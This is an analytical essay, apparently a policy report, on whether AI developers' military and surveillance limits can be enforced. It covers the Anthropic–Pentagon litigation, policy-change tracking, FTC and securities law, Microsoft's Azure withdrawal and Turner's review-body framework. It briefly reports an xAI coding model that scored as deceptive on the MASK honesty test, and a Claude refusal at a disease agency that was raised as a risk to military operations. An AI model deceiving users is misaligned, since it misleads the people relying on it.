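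This evidence helped Anthropic in court, but it also shows how little the company could do to enforce its limits. Anthropic cannot tell whether an analyst has broken the surveillance clause if it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built the two limits into its models as safeguards. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual for Pentagon work, and her account is more reliable because it rests on undisputed sworn evidence. The Pentagon's version of Claude keeps some of the safety training and has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

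Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, which is a good reason to listen to it about weapons, but the Pentagon knows more about what a weapon must do and could have run its own tests on Claude. The surveillance argument depends much less on technical knowledge. Anthropic argued that Congress should forbid a kind of surveillance it currently allows, and said it would not sell Claude for that purpose in the meantime.

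### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two cases on 9 March. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. In the case before Lin, Anthropic challenged that designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 act on federal supply chain security. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes § 4713 as rarely used. Challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

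Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects. She relied mainly on the timing and the officials' own words. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance and praised its work. Nobody in the government recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" the day after Amodei's statement.

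She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The company could then have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models.

The statute, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext, and thought Michael's "very close" email supported this.

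Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges acknowledged the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as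 a supply chain risk.

On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it was reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the company's claim of retaliation. Katsas called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail "deeply sobering".

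Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic fell within the act's definition of a supply chain risk. That would be a strange reason to dissent, so the summary probably omits the word "not" by mistake.

| Measure | Ruling | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under section 3252 | Unlawful (Lin) | Struck down |
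| Trump's order to federal agencies | Unlawful for agencies to carry out (Lin) | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Unlawful (Lin); the government conceded that no statute authorised it | Blocked |
| Designation under section 4713 | Lawful (D.C. Circuit, 2–1) | In force |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations under differently worded laws. Section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so it is easier to apply to a domestic company that nobody seriously regards as an enemy. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, as a direct supplier or subcontractor, from purchases covered by the Section 4713 designation. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and a company such as Lockheed Martin may use it for business unrelated to the Pentagon.

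The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because Lin and the D.C. Circuit reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had retaliated. Lin's view seems better supported on the contractor ban, which the government did not try to justify by citing any risk to military systems. It is less clear whether the Pentagon would have taken the narrower step of excluding Anthropic from its own systems if Amodei had refused in private.

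Katsas worried about models shutting down. If he meant that Anthropic might switch Claude off, that worry fits poorly with the evidence in Lin's court. It makes more sense if he meant that Claude might refuse a request during an operation, as it did at the disease control agency. But a contract clause does not make a model refuse requests. The Pentagon could have dealt with refusals by testing for them and asking for a model trained differently, whether or not it accepted the two limits.

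On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In California, the government had appealed to the Ninth Circuit against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit sided with Lin on retaliation, the Supreme Court would have more reason to take up the dispute.

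### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin's court that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It said its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the value of its $200 million agreement with the Pentagon.

Lin's March order prevented much of that damage, so the actual loss is probably smaller. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic said it had already lost billions of dollars in business, but no public breakdown supports that figure. The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The government replied that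 the company's revenue and valuation had grown since the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her order had been protecting the company for most of that time.

Accounts conflict on whether the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says it did so after the designation, but the government argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. By September, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

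Other companies were harmed as well. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. In April, Anthropic's leaders and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Around the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it. A company without a product that officials wanted so badly would have had a weaker position in court and in negotiations.

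Anthropic had accepted losing the Pentagon's business when Amodei offered to help with a transition, and both courts would allow the Pentagon to end that business. The threatened loss of billions came from the attempt to cut Anthropic off from everyone else, which Lin blocked. If her ruling survives, a developer that keeps a limit mainly risks losing sales to the customer that objects. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can also stop its contractors from using that developer for covered work, which could cost a small company with few civilian customers most of its income.

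### Limits that need two signatures

The Pentagon could not delete Anthropic's limits by itself. It had to ask, and when Anthropic said no, it had to find other suppliers.

But the contract governed only what the Pentagon did with Claude. An analyst who switched to another company's model in the summer of 2026 was no longer bound by Anthropic's surveillance clause, only by whatever terms the other company had accepted. Neither court had any reason to stop this. Lin protected Anthropic from punishment for keeping its limits, but she did not make the Pentagon accept them. A limit in one supplier's contract therefore restricts a military only while it needs that supplier or while the other suppliers insist on something similar. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the other suppliers were not insisting on similar limits.

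The dispute also doesn't show what happens when the developer itself wants to drop a limit. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the same negotiations without publicly announcing it at the time. If Amodei had also conceded the last two, no customer, employee or civilian could have gone to court to restore them. His refusal, at considerable risk to the company, is good evidence of what its leaders were willing to do in February 2026, but much weaker evidence of what they would do after several years of losing contracts to competitors, or of what their successors would do.

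The weapons limit is particularly open to revision, because Anthropic bases it on current AI not being reliable enough. If models improve enough, the company could lift the limit without contradicting anything Amodei wrote. He did not say how reliable a model would have to be, or name anyone outside the company who would check. Anthropic also competed in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest during the dispute, so it was evidently willing to work close to the limit.

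## How outsiders learn of a changed rule, and whether law can enforce the old one

Anthropic could sue in 2026 because the government had punished it for keeping its limits. When OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened theirs, nobody had an obvious case. A customer, investor or employee who wanted to reverse the change had to notice it and then find a law that required the company to keep the old rule.

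### Comparing versions of a published rule

The simplest way to detect a changed rule is to compare old and new copies of the page. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves web pages at irregular intervals, and anyone can compare two copies, as Washington Post reporters did with Google's principles. But this works only if somebody suspects a change and the archive saved the old version.

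Automated trackers can detect a changed policy without anyone suspecting a change. A program downloads each policy on a schedule, compares it with the previous version and flags what the company has added or deleted. Open Terms Archive keeps such records, and volunteers explain some of the changes. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* follows 59 AI platforms, and in autumn 2026 it flagged a revision of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 12 November.

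A program can find every changed word, but a person still has to work out which changes matter. This is harder when a company rearranges a whole policy, as OpenAI did in January 2024. Bai missed the removal of the military ban when summarizing the changes for Open Terms Archive. A volunteer could avoid this mistake by listing every prohibition in the old text and looking for each one in the new text.

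Some watchdogs check what companies do as well as what they write. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, publishes its findings on a site called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one of them. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The Midas Project could check the model against the rule because both the threshold and the score were available. AI companies do not publish comparable figures on military use, such as how often an air force has asked a model to rank targets.

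Researchers can also test the models directly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks which requests models refuse over time, using more than 400 social issues. The researchers found evidence that it could detect unannounced policy changes. The same method could show whether the public version of ChatGPT had begun to answer questions about choosing strike targets. It would not work for models on classified networks, which outsiders cannot query and which may have different filters.

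### Private exceptions and unenforced rules

Comparing versions of Meta's policy would not have revealed its exemption, because Meta never edited the policy. Such comparisons also cannot reveal the terms of a private contract. The Intercept had to sue for even redacted copies of the 2025 Pentagon agreements. Tillipman points out that outsiders may not know what type of contract a developer has signed, and they cannot judge whether the developer's red lines are enforceable without knowing this.

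Outsiders have an even harder time detecting when a company keeps a rule but doesn't follow it. A former Google employee accused Google of this in a confidential complaint filed in August 2025 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) described the complaint and the internal documents that came with it.

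In July 2024, Google's cloud division received a support request from an Israel Defense Forces email address. The sender wanted Gemini to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. The name on the request matched that of an employee at CloudEx, an Israeli company that a whistleblower who had worked at Google called a military contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and the sender later reported that the problem had resolved itself. Google's list of forbidden applications was still in force, and the whistleblower alleged that this work broke the company's promises on both weapons and surveillance.

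Google denied breaking its principles. It said it had answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. The low spending is good evidence that the Israeli military was not running a large operation through this account, but Google's list had no exception for small customers. Google's better defence is the principal purpose test, which a general-purpose model like Gemini would probably pass. However, a tool set up to find soldiers in drone footage raises the same dispute as Project Maven.

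The public learned of the episode only because an employee had access to the support records and somebody showed the complaint to a newspaper. Comparing copies of Google's principles would not have revealed it, because Google did not change the text until seven months after the episode.

### Customers and the Federal Trade Commission

A usage policy is part of a customer's contract, but it mostly restricts how that customer may use the model. It does not promise that nobody else will use the model in the forbidden ways. If a charity subscribed to ChatGPT in 2023 partly because OpenAI banned military use, OpenAI did not break its contract with the charity by later accepting an air force as a customer. Google's customers had even less to rely on, because the 2018 principles were not part of their contracts.

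The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act without a contract. In February 2024, a month after OpenAI deleted its ban, the FTC published *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*, a warning whose title seemed to describe the case.

However, the warning was about personal data. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the FTC's objection to companies that adopt looser data practices and tell consumers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". One of the FTC's precedents was a case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The FTC accused the company of changing its privacy policy, without telling customers or getting their consent, so that it could share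 data they had already provided.

The law is broader than the warning. A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

If the FTC had applied these tests to Google's deletion of its list in February 2025, it could probably have shown that military use affects some consumers' choices. A year later, for example, some customers boycotted OpenAI over its Pentagon deal. The FTC also pursues false "Made in USA" labels, which matter to buyers even when the product works just as well.

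It would have had more trouble showing that Google misled anyone. Google replaced one public text with another and did not claim that the old list still applied. Its announcement did not mention the deletion, but this would be deceptive only if it led a reasonable reader to think the list was still in force. OpenAI was more exposed to a claim of deception in January 2024, because it told readers it had made its policy clearer without telling them it had dropped the military ban.

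An unfairness case would be weaker still. The people most at risk from a Google weapon live in war zones and may never have used a Google product, so they are not the consumers this law protects. The closest parallel to Gateway Learning would be a user whose data Google used to train its models while the promise about weapons stood. She could say she shared her data relying on that promise, but Google never tied the promise to her data.

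If the FTC won, it would normally order the company to stop misleading people, and it would be very unlikely to make Google refuse weapons work indefinitely. Consumers cannot sue under this statute themselves, so a case depends on whether the agency is willing to bring one. EPIC, which has taken many privacy complaints to the FTC, criticised Google the day after the change, but there is no public record of an FTC complaint over any of the three reversals.

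### Investors and ethical codes

Alphabet's investors can sue under securities law over false or misleading statements. They have to show that the statement was false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The statement must also be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important when deciding whether to buy or sell shares.

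Ethical codes often fail this last test. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued because the company had promoted its ethics code while its chief executive was allegedly breaking it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treated the code as a statement of aspirations. According to the law firm Benesch, the court also held that the company had no duty to disclose the chief executive's conduct, because it had not suggested that everyone would always follow the code. Google has its headquarters in California, so a federal court there would have to follow this decision.

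The federal appeals court in New York took a similar view of Cigna, a health insurer. Cigna had published a code about acting with integrity and complying with the law while regulators were sending it more than 75 notices of rule-breaking. Judge Cabranes (2019), in *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, called the code "a textbook example of 'puffery'", a legal term for claims too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. The investors had also relied on Cigna's annual reports, which mentioned its compliance procedures and the "significant resources" it expected to spend on them, but Cabranes found these statements too generic as well. He contrasted them with an earlier case against Jinkosolar, a manufacturer whose statements to investors about its pollution equipment and 24-hour environmental teams were specific enough to support a claim.

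Courts sometimes allow claims based on codes of conduct instead of dismissing the codes as puffery. In the Southern District of New York's *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig* (2019), the jewellery company argued that the Cigna ruling required the judge to reject claims based on its code, but she refused to do so. Signet later settled with its investors for $240 million. Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen report that other courts have since allowed claims over codes, including some with fairly standard language.

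Google's list was more specific than Cigna's code, since Google named weapons and said it would not design or deploy AI for them. But this was a promise about future conduct, unlike Jinkosolar's description of equipment already in place. Such a promise is generally fraudulent only if the company did not mean it when it made it. Google cited its principles when it withdrew from the JEDI competition, which suggests it meant them. An investor who sued over the 2025 deletion alone would therefore probably lose.

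The whistleblower's complaint to the SEC has a better legal basis because it concerns conduct in 2024, when Google was still telling the public that the list applied. The former employee argued that Google had misled investors by contradicting policies it had also included in federal filings. The SEC can bring a case without proving that any investor relied on the statement or lost money. It would still have to show that the episode was material, and it is hard to show that one small support request mattered to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. Materiality would be easier to show for a pattern of such requests. The SEC declined to comment, and complaints do not automatically lead to an investigation.

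A successful case also would not restore the list. Investors would receive money for their losses, as Signet's did, and Google would have a reason to publish vaguer principles.

### Shareholder votes and company law

Shareholders can also propose changes at a company's annual meeting, but these proposals are normally only requests. The board can decline to act on one even if it wins a majority.

No such shareholder proposal has come close to passing at Alphabet. The 2025 proposal on customers' military and surveillance uses won 4.5% of the vote, or 562 million of about 12.5 billion votes, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025). Shareholders voted four months after Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue.

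In 2026 investors cited the removal as a reason for a new proposal. Zevin Asset Management argued in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) that Google had replaced a red line with a "discretionary framework", which left investors unable to tell when it would refuse a contract. The investors asked for a report on whether gaps in Alphabet's oversight could let customers use its services for surveillance or targeting, but they did not ask Google to restore the list.

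More than 40 investors and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, backed the proposal, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026). Alphabet replied that its existing disclosures provided meaningful transparency. The Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens also opposed the proposal, arguing that it singled out Israel by focusing on Project Nimbus.

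The proposal won 6.01% of the vote. Insiders own almost all of the ten-vote shares, which held 58.9% of the voting power. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates support among the other votes at 18.5%, assuming that all the ten-vote shares were voted with the board. The Canadian investor group SHARE (2026) and its partners proposed making the board's audit committee formally responsible for AI. Their proposal won 3.73%, or an estimated 11.5% without the ten-vote shares. As in 2025, most other voters seem to have sided with the board.

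Under SEC rules, a company can leave a repeat proposal off the ballot if it won less than 5% of the vote the first time. The company can therefore exclude a repeat of the 2025 proposal, which won 4.5%, but supporters of the 2026 data proposal can bring it back because it won 6%.

Company law gives shareholders little more help. Directors decide what a company sells, and American courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed business decision, including one to sell lawful products to an army after the company promised not to.

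Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025, but Alphabet is not. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so civilians in a war zone cannot sue even if the company's choices harm them. Courts must also accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have made. If OpenAI's directors decided that helping a democratic government defend itself benefits humanity, a shareholder would have little chance of persuading a court to overrule them. The usage policy is not part of the charter, so the company can rewrite it without a shareholder vote.

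### Staff who campaigned for the old rule

Google's employees, whose protest had led to the 2018 principles, had a stronger moral claim than its shareholders. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if somebody reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. An engineer who had turned down another job because of Google's promise about weapons might try this argument. Google could answer that it had addressed the principles to the general public and warned that it would adapt its approach over time.

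One former employee has gone to court in Britain, but his case alleges retaliation. The engineer, who worked at Google DeepMind in London, helped organise a petition asking Google to return to its original ban on weapons and surveillance tools. Several hundred colleagues signed it, according to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*. He also handed out flyers about Google's work for the Israeli military.

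A UK AI engineer claims that Google unfairly dismissed him in autumn 2025 and discriminated against him for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. He also argues that his emails and leaflets made him a whistleblower. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* reports that Google concluded he had resigned, which he denies, and that Google DeepMind disputed his account. If he wins, the ruling could help other employees speak up about a changed rule, but it would not require Google to restore the old one.

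### Laws that require companies to follow their own rules

American states have begun to give legal force to some of the rules AI developers write for themselves. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. As enacted, SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Google had faced a similar requirement for its AI principles, it would have had to explain why it removed its list.

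These laws concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so they do not cover promises about military customers in general. They also leave companies free to write weaker rules. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it, while its more detailed safety policy remained voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it can rewrite the framework without penalty if it follows the procedure.

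### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

A published rule can restrain a military customer if the rule is still in force and the company decides to apply it. Microsoft applied its own rule in September 2025, when it withdrew services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

Microsoft had already looked into the ministry's use of its technology. In May, after months of concern among employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' cloud services.

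On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to collect and analyse millions of Palestinians' mobile phone calls every day. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days later, the company announced a second review and assigned it to the law firm Covington & Burling.

Because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, the investigators worked from the company's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents, and did not read the ministry's files. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported parts of The Guardian's report. They included evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions involved. Smith thanked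 The Guardian, whose sources outside the company "had information we could not access".

The case shows that a cloud company can enforce its terms without spying on its customers, since billing and storage records can reveal a violation to someone who knows what to look for. But Microsoft's first review missed the problem, and the company began a second only after The Guardian, which had well-placed sources, published its report. Enforcement also depended on the surveillance rule already being in place. If Microsoft had deleted it in July, the report would still have embarrassed the company but would not have shown a breach.

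Microsoft was also free to act because it had sold to the ministry on standard commercial terms. Tillipman explains that a supplier in dispute with the American government under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep working and claim money later. Microsoft might therefore have found it much harder to cut off a Pentagon unit, even leaving aside what happened to Anthropic.

The withdrawal was narrow, and Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with software, cloud services and language translation, and to help protect Israel against cyberattacks. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, press reports suggested that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. The surveillance could then continue unless the competitor had a similar rule and enforced it. The people whose calls the unit had recorded could not insist on this,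 because they had no contract with either company.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 and promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). It had also given employees a way to report possible misuse anonymously, which might reveal the next case without press reporting. The digital rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises. Google gave no substantive answer, and Amazon did not acknowledge the letter.

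## Proposals for limits a developer cannot rewrite alone

Microsoft could act against the Israeli unit because its rule against mass surveillance was still in force. Several people have proposed ways to keep a limit in force even after the developer wants to remove it. These proposals all face a problem that economists described long before AI companies wrote usage policies.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

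In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed what they called time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today may no longer be the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better policy. People expect this, so they build despite the announcement.

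Google's 2018 promise about weapons is a similar case. It helped settle a dispute with staff and probably helped with hiring. By 2025 Google had already had most of that benefit, but it was still giving up any contracts the promise ruled out. Google could therefore have been sincere in 2018 and still had a reason to drop the promise later.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a different reason, that the world had become more dangerous. If it had, that would be new information, and a sensible rule leaves room for it. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed its limits because it learned something or because it wants a contract, and the company may not know either. This is a reason to let someone who doesn't profit from the contract decide.

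Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise binds when breaking it would leave the person who made it worse off than keeping it. People can arrange this on purpose, for example by signing a contract with a penalty. He also pointed out that being unable to give way can be an advantage in a negotiation, because the other side has little reason to keep pressing.

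### What a ban is worth in dollars

Suppose a developer bans military work, and dropping the ban would cost it $60 million: $30 million to replace staff who resign, $20 million in lost customers and $10 million in other costs. (These figures are invented.) An army offers it one contract a year, with expected profits of $20 million, then $50 million, then $90 million. The developer turns down the first two and drops the ban for the third. It looks principled for the first two years, when neither offer exceeds the cost of dropping the ban.

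Now suppose the developer must give 30 days' notice before dropping the ban. There is a 20% chance that the army signs with a rival during that time, so the expected profit is only 80% of what the contract would earn. Staff and customers also have time to organise, which raises the cost of dropping the ban by $20 million, to $80 million. The developer therefore drops the ban only if the contract would earn more than $100 million in profit.

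A $50 million penalty raises the threshold from $60 million to $110 million if the developer is certain to pay, but only to $85 million if there is an even chance of enforcement. California's SB 53, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, would barely raise the threshold.

Under an outside veto, the developer must ask an independent body for permission to lift the ban, and expects it to refuse three times out of four. Asking costs $20 million in bad publicity whatever the answer, and lifting the ban costs the other $40 million. Because the chance of approval is one in four, the developer asks only if a quarter of the profit left after that $40 million exceeds $20 million, so the contract must be worth more than $120 million. If the body is certain to refuse, no contract is large enough to justify asking. But if the developer can replace the body's members for $10 million, it will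 do so for any contract worth more than $70 million.

| Arrangement | Profit needed to drop the ban | Does the ban survive the $90 million offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can drop it at once | $60 million | No |
| 30 days' notice | $100 million | Yes |
| $50 million penalty, certain | $110 million | Yes |
| $50 million penalty, even chance of enforcement | $85 million | No |
| Outside body that refuses three times in four | $120 million | Yes |
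| Outside body the developer can replace for $10 million | $70 million | No |

A customer can also make it expensive to keep the ban. If the army threatens to withdraw $40 million of other business, the threshold under the certain penalty falls from $110 million to $70 million. Anthropic faced a much larger threat of this kind in 2026 and still kept its two limits. Its leaders may have expected a reversal to do even more harm to their staffing and reputation, or they may have acted on conviction, which is not part of the example and which outsiders can hardly measure in advance.

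If Anthropic had been unable to lift its limits, the Pentagon would have had less reason to threaten it. A government might still punish such a company as a warning to others, or use a law like the Defense Production Act to override the limits.

### Turner's framework

Alex Turner, the researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, drafted a 25-page plan in March 2026 for limits that Google could not quietly drop. He later published a version for any AI company as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It covers police forces, immigration agencies and foreign governments as well as the Pentagon.

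One of the framework's two standards covers the use of force. It bars the company's AI from any system that selects and engages targets unless an identifiable person controls each engagement and forms an independent judgment. A system that produces recommendations too fast for anyone to evaluate fails this test, even if an officer is nominally in charge. An officer could use a model to rank strike targets, but could not approve a hundred names in ten minutes. The standard is more specific than Google's contract, which calls only for "appropriate" oversight.

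The standard on surveillance forbids using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who are not individually identified subjects of an investigation. It covers data bought from brokers, and lists of identified people count as profiles. This would close the loophole that Brad Carson, the former Army lawyer, described in OpenAI's contract, where a single search of bought data might not count as surveillance. The standard also requires a judge's approval to analyse any individual who is American or on American soil.

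Turner's proposal would also restrict where models can run. Work related to either standard would have to stay on servers that the company can monitor, and the company would have to be able to suspend the service within 72 hours. Customers on sealed networks would get only narrow models, such as ones for translation or maintenance, after researchers had tried to remove other abilities. These rules address the problem that a company cannot enforce limits on uses it cannot see. But they would also make the Pentagon more worried about suppliers switching off a model during an operation, one of the fears behind the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic.

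A seven-person review body would check contracts against the standards. Four members would come from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from another field, such as the law of war. The body would normally have ten business days to review a sensitive contract before signature, and could take ten more.

The body could veto only changes to the company's monitoring and suspension systems, so it could not block a contract. If it found that a contract broke a standard, the chief scientist or the chief executive could go ahead anyway but would have to explain why in writing. The company's AI staff would see the number of these overrides in a yearly report. If at least six of the seven members still objected, or at least five in a case about force, they could take the matter to a board committee, which would not have to act. Turner has said he included the board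 provision partly as something to give up in negotiations.

Turner's plan would make a reversal harder but not prevent it, and mostly works like a notice period. The company could retire a standard only after Congress had passed binding rules at least as strong, and only if the chief scientist and five of the body's seven members agreed. But the company could also change the body on 30 days' notice to its AI staff, provided it disclosed any unresolved findings. It could even dissolve the body on the same terms, which would leave nobody to vote on the standards.

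The public would not officially see anything. The yearly report would go only to AI staff, who could not tell from a count of, say, three overrides whether the contracts involved drones or databases. Anyone assigned to a project could also ask whether leaders had overruled the body on it. If leaders had, the company could not require that person to stay on the project.

Still, secrets shared with thousands of employees tend to leak. *Why I left Google DeepMind* recounts that Turner told the roughly 250 signers of his petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, not to share it outside the company, but The New York Times reported on it anyway. News of an unusually high number of overrides would probably reach a newspaper too.

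Outsiders would have little power to enforce the framework. The company would write its standards into contracts, so the customer would owe the company some duties, and a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. A civilian harmed by a breach would have no rights under those contracts. Turner also wanted a company lawyer at the body's deliberations so that legal privilege would keep its findings out of court. The privilege is less certain than the framework implies, because courts ask whether the purpose of a discussion was to get legal advice. If the privilege held, a plaintiff could not obtain the best evidence that the company had known about a problem.

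This concession was part of Turner's argument to Google that the framework was in the company's interest. He cited *Al Shimari v. CACI*, in which a federal appeals court in 2026 affirmed a $42 million verdict against a defence contractor over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. A record of careful review might help an AI company defend itself against a similar claim. However, CACI supplied interrogators who worked at the prison, while a company that supplies a general-purpose model is further from the harm. Turner acknowledges that no court has yet held an AI provider liable on this basis.

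Google never gave Turner an answer. Over lunch in March he proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the plan. They referred him to colleagues, who liked it but said he would not hear back for months. Google signed its classified agreement before the end of April.

Turner's design relies on the chief scientist to choose good members at the start. Dean, who held that post, left Google that summer to found a start-up, so the plan would have been tested within months if Google had adopted it. Turner had prepared for such a departure by having the body's chair inherit the chief scientist's powers, but there would have been no chair if Dean had not yet appointed anyone.

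### Hassabis's case for trust

When negotiating with Google, Hassabis tried to get formal safeguards for DeepMind that did not depend on anyone's goodwill, but he came to doubt that such safeguards work. He later said even a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". He worked instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up.

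The best evidence for his view comes from another company, OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had full legal power to dismiss him, but his supporters could make that power too damaging to use.

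Turner replied that an insider faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives, such as shares in the company and friendships with colleagues. He also asked what Hassabis's influence had achieved, since Google's classified agreement had weaker limits than OpenAI's. He conceded that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, which is hard to rule out because outsiders don't know what Google would have signed without him.

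In *Trust is not Governance*, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind argued from the laboratory's record. The ethics board that Google promised in 2014 reportedly met once, informally, in 2015 before Google effectively abandoned it. Google removed the exclusions from its 2018 principles in 2025, and the Pentagon contract followed in 2026. Kirsch called that contract the "litmus test" of Hassabis's decision to rely on trust.

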